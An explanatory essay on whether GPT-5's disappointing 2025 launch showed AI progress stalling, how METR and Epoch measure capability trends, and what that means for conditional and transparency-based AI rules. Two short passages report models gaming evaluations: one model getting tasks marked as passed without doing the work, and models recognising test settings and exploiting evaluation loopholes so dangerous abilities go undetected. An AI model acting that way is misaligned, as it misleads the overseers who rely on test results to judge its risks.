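# Conditional and trend-based AI regulation as a reply to arguments from a single model release

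## What was argued from the GPT-5 launch, and what were the replies?

OpenAI released GPT-5, a set of large language models, on 7 August 2025, during a debate over whether governments should write special rules for frontier models. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. People who want such rules mostly fear what later models may be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Many users found GPT-5 disappointing, and some officials and commentators concluded that models that dangerous were a long way off, and that the case for strict rules was therefore weaker.

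Defenders of regulation have three replies. The trend reply is that policy should follow measured trends in AI ability, and one launch is a poor guide to them. The if-then reply is that many proposed rules take effect only if dangerous abilities appear, so they impose little burden if those abilities never do. The transparency reply is that laws that only make companies disclose what they are doing impose a small enough burden to be worth keeping even if progress is slow.

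### The launch

After GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, people used the name "GPT-5" as shorthand for the whole next generation of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*. OpenAI encouraged this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a human expert in every field. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, reported this claim alongside his later remark that the term is not useful. Altman had also said he was "scared" by GPT-5's abilities, and at the launch he promoted it as a "PhD-level expert" in everyone's pocket.

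The name GPT-5 also implied a large increase in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 had multiplied the compute for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text, by about 100. GPT-5 did not bring an increase of that size. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, a newsletter issue from the day after the launch, reported his remark and Altman's explanation that OpenAI had mainly aimed for usefulness and a low price.

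The test results fitted that description. GPT-5 roughly matched o3, an OpenAI model from that spring, on several coding benchmarks, and it scored well below xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. But it set a record for time horizon, which measures how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability.

Problems with the rollout made a modest improvement look worse. ChatGPT's new router, which picks the model that answers each question, broke. Usage limits were tight, and users disliked the new model's personality. OpenAI had withdrawn its older models without warning, and customers protested until it brought GPT-4o back. Altman conceded that the company had "totally screwed up some things".

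Within days of the launch, news outlets were questioning whether AI would keep improving. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, collected several of the headlines. New Scientist reported that progress was slowing, the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI did not get much better. The Conversation's *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued* (2025) raised the same question on 11 August. Newport gave an argument for this concern in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his New Yorker article. He explained that the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from improvements in pretraining. If those gains were ending, the AI of 2025 might be about as good as AI would get for a while.

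### What officials and commentators concluded

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, posted a statement on X describing the state of the field as "Goldilocks". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the statement, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted it in full. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", Sacks wrote, referring to predictions of a "rapid take-off" in which one model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and becomes a superintelligence. He argued that leading models were instead "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that companies kept overtaking one another. He also called forecasts of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

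People have read more into this post than it contains. Sacks praised "strong improvement" in the models and warned that the situation could change. He mentioned neither GPT-5 nor regulation by name. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, grouped Sacks's reasons under competition, open-source models, a division of labour between general and specialised products, and the continuing need for human oversight. None of these is a claim that models have stopped improving. Clustering describes the gaps between companies, which can stay small at any rate of progress. Tyler Cowen, the economist who reprinted the post, said alongside it that he was "quite pleased with GPT-5", so a reader could agree with Sacks without finding the launch disappointing.

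Sacks's claim that the leading models were close in capability was the weaker part of his case. In 2025 he had counted five major American companies competing at the frontier. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported a September 2026 post in which Sacks, who had left his White House post that spring, described OpenAI and Anthropic as "a duopoly". His view of the danger had barely changed, so his confidence evidently did not depend on the models staying close. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, also from September 2026, he called the public mood "a panic" and said the risks were manageable.

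Others went further than Sacks in August and September 2025. Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, called imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". Transformer's *AI’s child safety failures are becoming unignorable* quoted him alongside Dean Ball, who had just left the administration and said that most people in it thought an "intelligence explosion" unlikely. In the New York Times, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's methods, argued that GPT-5 showed that scaling (making models bigger) had stopped working, and that "many things, from regulation to research strategy" needed rethinking. He did not say in that passage that rules should be looser. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* pointed out that he did not mention that OpenAI had not scaled GPT-5 up much.

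It is doubtful that any of this changed policy much. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate in Washington, reported that people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Lovely linked the mood to President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which came shortly after Sacks's post. But Transformer had reported on 8 August that a backlog of licence applications was delaying H20 shipments, so that policy was already under way. The White House had also published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, two weeks before the launch, and Trump used his speech on it to call for a federal framework that would override state AI laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the misreading of GPT-5 was dangerous, but in *GPT-5* he too described the launch as "the latest talking point" for people whose course was already set.

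### The argument in steps

Neither Sacks, Krishnan nor Marcus wrote the whole argument down in one place. Put together from what they and the headline writers each supplied, it runs like this:

1. GPT-5, the most anticipated AI release to date, disappointed.
2. So AI progress is stalling.
3. So the dangers people fear from more capable models are remote.
4. So rules aimed at those dangers are unnecessary.

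Hardly anyone disputed that the launch disappointed. Even Mowshowitz, who firmly held that progress was fast, began by saying everyone agreed the release was botched. The three inferences drawn from the launch are the problem. "Stalling" is a claim about a rate of change, and a single product is one data point. Slower progress also doesn't imply that AGI is remote. According to Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, Marcus himself put AGI some 8 to 15 years away, which Mowshowitz thought was "crazy soon". Lovely raised a related worry about models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download. A series of releases that each add only a little to the risk of biological weapons can still end at a model that gives real help, and nobody can recall it.

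The last step of the argument, from "the dangers are remote" to "the rules are unnecessary," is missing a premise. A rule against a remote danger is bad only if it imposes a burden worth avoiding, and whether it does depends on how the rule works.

### Rules that wait

A town on a river might adopt a flood plan that requires the council to close the riverside road and evacuate the low streets when the water at the bridge reaches four metres. The plan is a conditional rule, and the four-metre mark is its trigger, the condition that switches a duty on. Writing the plan and reading the gauge every year is a fixed cost, which the town pays whether or not there is a flood. Closing the road and housing evacuees is a triggered cost, which it pays only if the river reaches that mark. Scrapping the plan after one dry summer would therefore save only the cost of reading the gauge.

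An if-then rule for AI works the same way. Its trigger may be a capability threshold, meaning a defined ability that requires extra safeguards once a model has it, or a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training compute above which the rule applies to a model or its developer. Some companies have voluntarily made if-then commitments in published safety frameworks, which set out their thresholds and the safeguards tied to them.

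A transparency rule makes developers publish or report their safety practices, test results and incidents, but leaves them free to build models as they like. These duties apply whether or not a model has a dangerous ability, so nearly all of their cost is fixed. The best-known American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, less than two months after the GPT-5 launch. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) places the act in a regulatory tradition that goes back to inspections and reporting duties for nuclear power.

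### Who replied, and to which step

The trend reply disputes step 2, the claim that progress is stalling, and it was the reply people actually made in August 2025. It appeared first in newsletters and on social media. The editor of Transformer initially called GPT-5 "surprisingly incremental", but within a day he wrote that he had been too hasty, because earlier leaps had come from huge increases in compute and this release had involved no such increase. He also quoted Beth Barnes, who runs METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, saying that GPT-5 was "somewhat above-trend". Lovely argued that the critics' comparison was uneven, because they compared GPT-4 with the much older GPT-3 but GPT-5 with rival products released within the previous few months. Ball, no ally of the safety campaigners, said people who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 were "fooling themselves".

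By the following week, concern had shifted from commentators to government. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would pick up the story of a slowdown, and that the worst result might be "people like Sacks having a false sense of security". It laid much of the blame on OpenAI for giving the name GPT-5 to a refinement instead of saving it for a bigger model.

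If the trend reply succeeds, the argument fails at step 2 and the burden of rules becomes irrelevant. But the reply depends on the trend, and would fail if progress really did level off.

Someone who makes the if-then reply or the transparency reply can grant that GPT-5 disappointed, that progress is stalling and even that the dangers are remote, and still object to step 4. Under the if-then reply, the expensive duties apply only once models have the abilities that trigger them. Defenders of the transparency reply concede that companies pay from the first day, but hold that the cost is small and the information is worth having.

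These two replies were mostly not responses to the GPT-5 launch. Companies had if-then commitments before it, and the fuller case for adopting rules that impose little burden under uncertainty comes in more general writing, such as the essay *Radical Optionality*. In August 2025, the closest argument to the transparency reply came from a disappointed customer, the consultant Said Kaymakci, in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025). He accepted that the technology had reached a plateau but drew the opposite conclusion from the one in step 4. He had long worried that overregulation would hand the advantage to China. Now he wanted outside audits, protection for whistle-blowers and a federal board with power to pause or recall dangerous systems, partly because overstated promises can mislead investors and partly because schools and agencies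 had come to depend on one erratic supplier. "If the AI revolution is real, it will survive transparency", he wrote, and if it is not, he thought it better to find out early. His proposals go well beyond a transparency rule, though, and most of the harms he described do not depend on further progress in AI.

The debate over SB 53 that September centred on cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, backed the bill, arguing that it would formalise what Anthropic and other developers already did. The opponents described in Albergotti's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (2025) feared a slippery slope; they did not argue that AI had slowed down. OpenAI compared the bill to CEQA, a 1970 California environmental law that began as a simple requirement and, according to Albergotti, grew into a source of endless lawsuits. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group,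 published an analyst's complaint that the bill punished missing paperwork rather than actual harm. The trend reply does not answer these objections, because a law can expand or lead to lawsuits whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly.

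## What can a single model release show about the pace of AI progress?

GPT-5's release was a poor sample of what AI developers could build at the time, because OpenAI chose the model's name, release date and size for its own reasons. A fair sample could have been useful evidence about the pace of AI progress, even as a single data point.

### Names, dates and comparisons

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was probably an earlier attempt at a GPT-5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch noted that many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. If OpenAI had called the February model GPT-5, the model it released in August would have had a more modest name and probably fewer headlines, but the same abilities. On Epoch's account, commercial pressure also affected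 the timing, because Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at coding and OpenAI released what it could make in the time it had.

How people judge a launch also depends on which older model they compare it with, as Lovely complained at the time. METR's time horizons show how much the choice matters. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's January 2026 re-estimate, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

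GPT-5's horizon was about 61 times GPT-4's, which makes the release look like a major advance, but less than twice o3's, which makes it look like a minor update. The gains differ mainly because GPT-4 was 29 months old when GPT-5 launched, while o3 was less than four months old. The implied doubling time of the horizon is similar in both comparisons, at about 148 days from GPT-4 and about 137 days from o3.

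The comparison with GPT-4 makes GPT-5's gains look a little larger than they are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and GPT-4's horizon was at the bottom of the easier range.

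### Does the missing scale-up count as evidence?

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the hundredfold increases of earlier GPT generations. OpenAI probably trained it on less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5's release can't show that scaling has stopped working, because OpenAI didn't scale up pretraining for it.

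Critics can reasonably reply that OpenAI had plenty of money and strong reasons to impress people, so it would have built a much bigger model if the extra size would have brought a large improvement. On this view, the fact that it didn't is itself evidence of a slowdown.

The answer depends on what each kind of training costs. Post-training is the later stage, in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. Epoch says developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024 they found new techniques for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch's example, a model has $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, so tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million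 and tripling post-training another $4 million. A company in that position would triple post-training first, even if more pretraining would still improve the model.

There is some evidence that scaling up pretraining still worked. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, using eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and its scores were on or above the projected line. But matching the trend was not enough to make it a good product. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

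The missing scale-up is therefore decent evidence that pretraining had become a worse investment, but weak evidence about the overall rate of progress. The remaining objection is that progress may slow when the cheap gains run out. Epoch partly agreed. It thought post-training could not keep growing at its 2025 pace for much more than a year, and although it expected larger training runs to resume, it allowed that shortages of good data and training tasks might get in the way. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 figures, also forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. This is a reasonable forecast, but testing it requires models released after GPT-5.

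Ryan Greenblatt accepted part of the critics' case in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). GPT-5 apparently did not use a much better pretrained model, which he took as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns to pretraining. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. A reader asked whether he was updating too much on one release, but he was mostly updating on all of 2025. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than in 2024 (185 days) and historically (about 210 days). This was still too slow for the fastest forecasts, and he had hoped, or feared, to see 8-hour horizons by August.

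### The step from o3 to GPT-5

METR's January 2026 table makes it possible to test what the GPT-5 result could rule out. METR's *Evaluation reports* page dates its o3 report to 16 April 2025 and its GPT-5 report to 7 August, 113 days later. A horizon of *h* minutes that doubles every *d* days should reach *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes after *t* days. The table gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit goes.

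| Assumption about progress after o3 | Expected horizon on 7 August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days (fit since 2019) | about 180 minutes |
| Doubling every 131 days (fit since 2023) | about 220 minutes |
| Doubling every 89 days (fit since 2024) | about 293 minutes |
| No progress at all | 121 minutes |
| **METR's estimate for GPT-5** | **214 minutes (interval 117 to 480)** |

All four predictions fall inside the interval. So would a prediction based on a doubling every 57 days, a rate nobody was claiming. The result is therefore consistent both with progress having stopped and with its speed having doubled.

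The result is barely consistent with no progress, and a stricter test would probably rule that out. GPT-5 and o3 attempted the same tasks, so a mistake about how hard those tasks are would shift both scores in the same direction and mostly cancel out when they are compared. GPT-5 was very likely better than o3, but the result is much less useful for telling whether the improvement came at the previous pace or twice that pace.

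The 131-day and 89-day figures are also partly circular. METR fitted them to data that include GPT-5 and later models, so nobody could have used them to make a prediction in August. The slowest figure is the safest because METR had already published a doubling time of about seven months in March 2025, before either model came out.

The point estimates are also uncertain. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the estimate was 94 minutes for o3 and 138 for GPT-5, which gives a doubling time of about 204 days, very close to the long-run trend. When METR moved to 228 tasks in January, the estimate rose by 29% for o3 and 55% for GPT-5, and the implied doubling time fell to 137 days, although neither model had changed. The January numbers are not final either, since METR corrected an error in its analysis in March 2026.

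Most of this noise comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR estimated that only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just 5 of those. A single model's results also vary more among tasks of similar length than a time horizon suggests. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

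### What would count as a break in the trend

More releases help because the competing predictions diverge over time. A year after o3, the best model would still have a time horizon of two hours if there had been no progress. It would be past seven hours with a doubling time of 196 days, near fourteen with 131 days, and at about thirty-five with 89 days. Even if the measurement error on a single model stays as large, the no-progress prediction soon falls well outside the error range.

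Some errors that make individual estimates unreliable also have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR treats as exactly known. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task is really twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. However, METR's own change of tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on its harder tasks, which would bias the slope.

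A break should also appear at more than one developer, because a company can have a bad year while the field does well. OpenAI's decision to build a cheaper model in the summer of 2025, for example, was weak evidence of what Anthropic or Google could do. The break should also appear on more than one measure, because METR's tasks are nearly all about software. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page describes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Even with a broad measure, the leading model can differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first overall in September 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

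An upward break of this kind has happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures and found a clear acceleration in several of them, starting around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch added that maths and programming are easy targets for the new training methods because a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may be narrower than it looks. For a slowdown to be convincing, the best models from several companies would have to fall below the trend for perhaps two or three quarters, on both time horizons and broader tests.

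### The same rule for alarming models

A rule against judging the pace of AI progress from a single model applies to impressive models as well as disappointing ones. One impressive result came in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart at around 16 hours, the top of the range its tasks could reliably measure. Some people on social media reacted with alarm.

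In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus gave three reasons for calm: the chart used a 50% success rate, which is a low bar for work that has to be reliable; it covered only software tasks; and Mythos was not far off the existing trend on the ECI. Comparing a model with the trend is the right kind of argument, and he should have done the same in August 2025, when he drew much broader conclusions from GPT-5. His point about reliability is weaker as an argument about pace, because METR has found that horizons at 80% success are shorter but grow at a very similar rate.

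Ajeya Cotra's reaction to an earlier Anthropic model was a harder case. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) revisits her January prediction that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks of that prediction, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and she decided that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Cotra, who now works at METR, knew the estimate was unreliable, since its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extending the seven-month trend from o3 would have given about six hours at that date, so Opus 4.6 could still have been on trend. The result did rule out no progress since o3, because the whole interval was above o3's. Her update looks better in hindsight because Mythos followed within three months.

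In a November 2026 study, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. The main measurement, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

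This is much better evidence than a launch because it covers a year of models, including some that Anthropic had not released. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that, on public models alone, a person could still argue that Mythos was a one-off step and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. The internal models make that argument hard to sustain. Launches are also a weak measure of progress because the public may see a company's best work months late or never.

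But the evidence comes from one developer and relies heavily on one family of benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's own caveats: the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR put the plausible range for the acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a lot on trust. By the standard applied to the slowdown claim, acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but acceleration across the industry still needs confirmation from other companies.

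### The record after GPT-5

The first results after GPT-5 would have misled anyone who considered them one at a time. In November 2025 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's next measured model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 on the same set of tasks. That increase alone implies a doubling time of about 14 months, half the pace of the long-run trend, yet METR called the result "on-trend". A month later it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on those tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, more than double GPT-5's. The estimates of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 16 hours for Mythos followed in the next five months.

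Taken together, the models kept to the faster trend. A chart on Dror Poleg's website, which uses METR's fits with data up to April 2026, shows a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as the 131 days in METR's January table. Later results are harder to interpret because the newest models had reached the top of METR's range.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment.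 When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The ECI rose steadily over the same period. Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025. In September 2026, Lee's analysis put GPT-6 Astra at 166, and Epoch's launch page put it at 167. The gain of about 16 points in 13 months is close to the 15 points a year since April 2024 that Epoch reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Small differences between scores shouldn't be given much weight. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and a few weeks later Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

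In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1, just behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so three companies were within a point or two of one another. Sacks was right in August 2025 that the leading models were bunched together, and the group had since risen about 16 points.

Users' reactions to a launch continued to be a poor guide to progress, as they had been in August 2025. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that those two models topped the ECI. TheZvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* found that feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was still mostly negative because, although it solved extremely hard problems, it often misunderstood what users wanted.

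The sceptics' strongest argument comes from real work. Hong gave six models tasks from jobs at Epoch, and no model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that time horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. He also found that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular extrapolations implied, so the gap was widening.

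Naam is probably right about the level of capability. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore a few hours at most, whereas METR's tasks had put Mythos at about 16 hours months earlier. But the same data are evidence against a stall, because the two success rates were 23% and 13% in March and at least doubled in seven months. Progress on messy work looks slower than the benchmark trend but still substantial.

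By the end of November 2026, none of these measures had shown the slowdown that people inferred from GPT-5, though it could still come. METR says it has seen no sign of the exponential growth slowing. But it also points out that the early part of a curve that eventually levels off looks just like an exponential, so we can't tell from the trend when growth might level off.

Following the trend would have been just as reasonable if the trend had later broken. Suppose every developer's models after GPT-5 had stayed at time horizons of three or four hours, and the ECI had stayed near 150. By the spring of 2026, METR's chart would have been plainly flat, and people who follow trends would have had to accept that progress had stalled. Those who announced a stall in August 2025 would have been right, but only by luck, because GPT-5's measured horizon was higher than o3's and close to the existing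 trend.

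## Can regulators measure AI progress well enough to act on it?

The evidence against a stall came mostly from METR and Epoch, two private research groups. Their readers can allow for uncertainty in the figures, but an official who acts on the same charts can tolerate less of it. A company that must pay for new safeguards because its model crossed a threshold can dispute the threshold, the test and the score.

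Regulators need more accurate measurements for some decisions than for others. They only need to know the rough direction of progress to reject the claim that AI has stalled, or to decide whether to fund a testing programme for another year. To trigger an expensive duty for a particular model, they need to know how capable that model is, and existing measurements are much weaker evidence of that.

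### How far one number can move

When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of three hours or more, the new tasks alone would have brought GPT-5 under the rule almost six months after its release.

The problem was far worse by June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its horizon came out at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated by getting a task marked as passed without doing the work. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to some 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The two higher figures also exceed 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable range. The lowest is slightly below the roughly 12 hours METR had given Claude Opus 4.6 in February,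 while the highest would be the biggest jump on the chart.

METR warned that the figures were not robust. That is a good answer from a research group, but a regulator with a deadline would still have to pick a figure. No choice is neutral, because a model that gets around a scoring program has failed the task but has also shown some of the skill relevant to cyberattacks.

### Tests that wear out

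Most measures of AI progress draw on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and benchmarks don't stay useful. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair problems, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Some of the problems had been in frontier models' training data, which raises scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

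FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, so it can no longer separate the best models. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

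Test scores can't pass 100%, so they flatten near that ceiling however fast models are improving. This saturation can look like a slowdown. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that during 2025 the leading models went from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, but only from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The smaller rise is not a sign of slower progress in science, because models had only 25 points left to gain on GPQA Diamond.

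The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually like electricity, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both groups thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. A law that named one of those benchmarks in 2025 could easily remain in force after the benchmark had stopped distinguishing newer systems from older ones.

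The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model that behaves differently under test may look less dangerous than it is, while leaked test questions make a model look more capable than it is, and officials can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

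### When the measures disagree

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that performance on its cyber tasks was above the earlier trend. In September Ramez Naam read OpenAI's figures for real research tasks as flat for 2026, but OpenAI's own account of its agents shows rising success rates.

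The British finding and a fairly slow rate of progress on research can both be right. A cyber task usually has a clear end, because the attack either works or fails, whereas much of research is deciding what is worth trying. Regulators should not average the two into one figure for "AI progress". A rule about cyberattacks should follow the cyber measure, and a rule about AI systems that build their own successors should follow the research measure, even if one is rising much faster than the other.

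Narayanan and Kapoor raise a deeper objection, that benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. They think a model could fix SWE-bench problems better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer, and that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Some of the 2025 evidence supports them. Bengio and colleagues noted that while models were answering 85% of GPQA questions correctly, they succeeded less than 40% of the time on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service.

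*AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but estimates that it is smaller. It gives special weight to RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of engineering and research tasks, as evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. The disagreement is still open, and data like OpenAI's research-task figures could settle it.

The gap between test scores and practical usefulness often matters less to a safety regulator than to an economist. During 2025, the leading models' success rate at turning a known software vulnerability into a working exploit in a single attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30%. A firm can't let a system that fails six times in ten handle its customers, but an attacker can tolerate seven failures in ten because they can try again. The gap matters more for biological weapons, where a model may troubleshoot a virology protocol as well as an expert while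 a novice may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

### Who would take the readings

Britain's institute runs its own tests. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, evaluates models with their developers. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). The European Commission appointed a 60-member scientific panel in June 2026 to support enforcement of the EU's AI Act, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

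Access is as much of a problem as money. The same Transformer issue quoted Dave Kasten, a Washington safety advocate, saying that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew of it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government had apparently been surprised and had to improvise. An agency that first sees a model at or near its release is measuring the frontier as it was weeks or months earlier.

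In the *International AI Safety Report*, more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, assess existing research without recommending particular policies. The first edition came out in January 2025. Later that year the team published an interim "Key Update" because it had decided that the field was moving too fast for an annual report. The second edition, published in February 2026, forecast that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That range is a fair summary of the evidence, but it is too wide to use for setting a trigger.

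The report also shows why figures should be published with their definitions. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's figure for GPT-5, released six months earlier, was over two hours because METR's measure allows for failure half the time.

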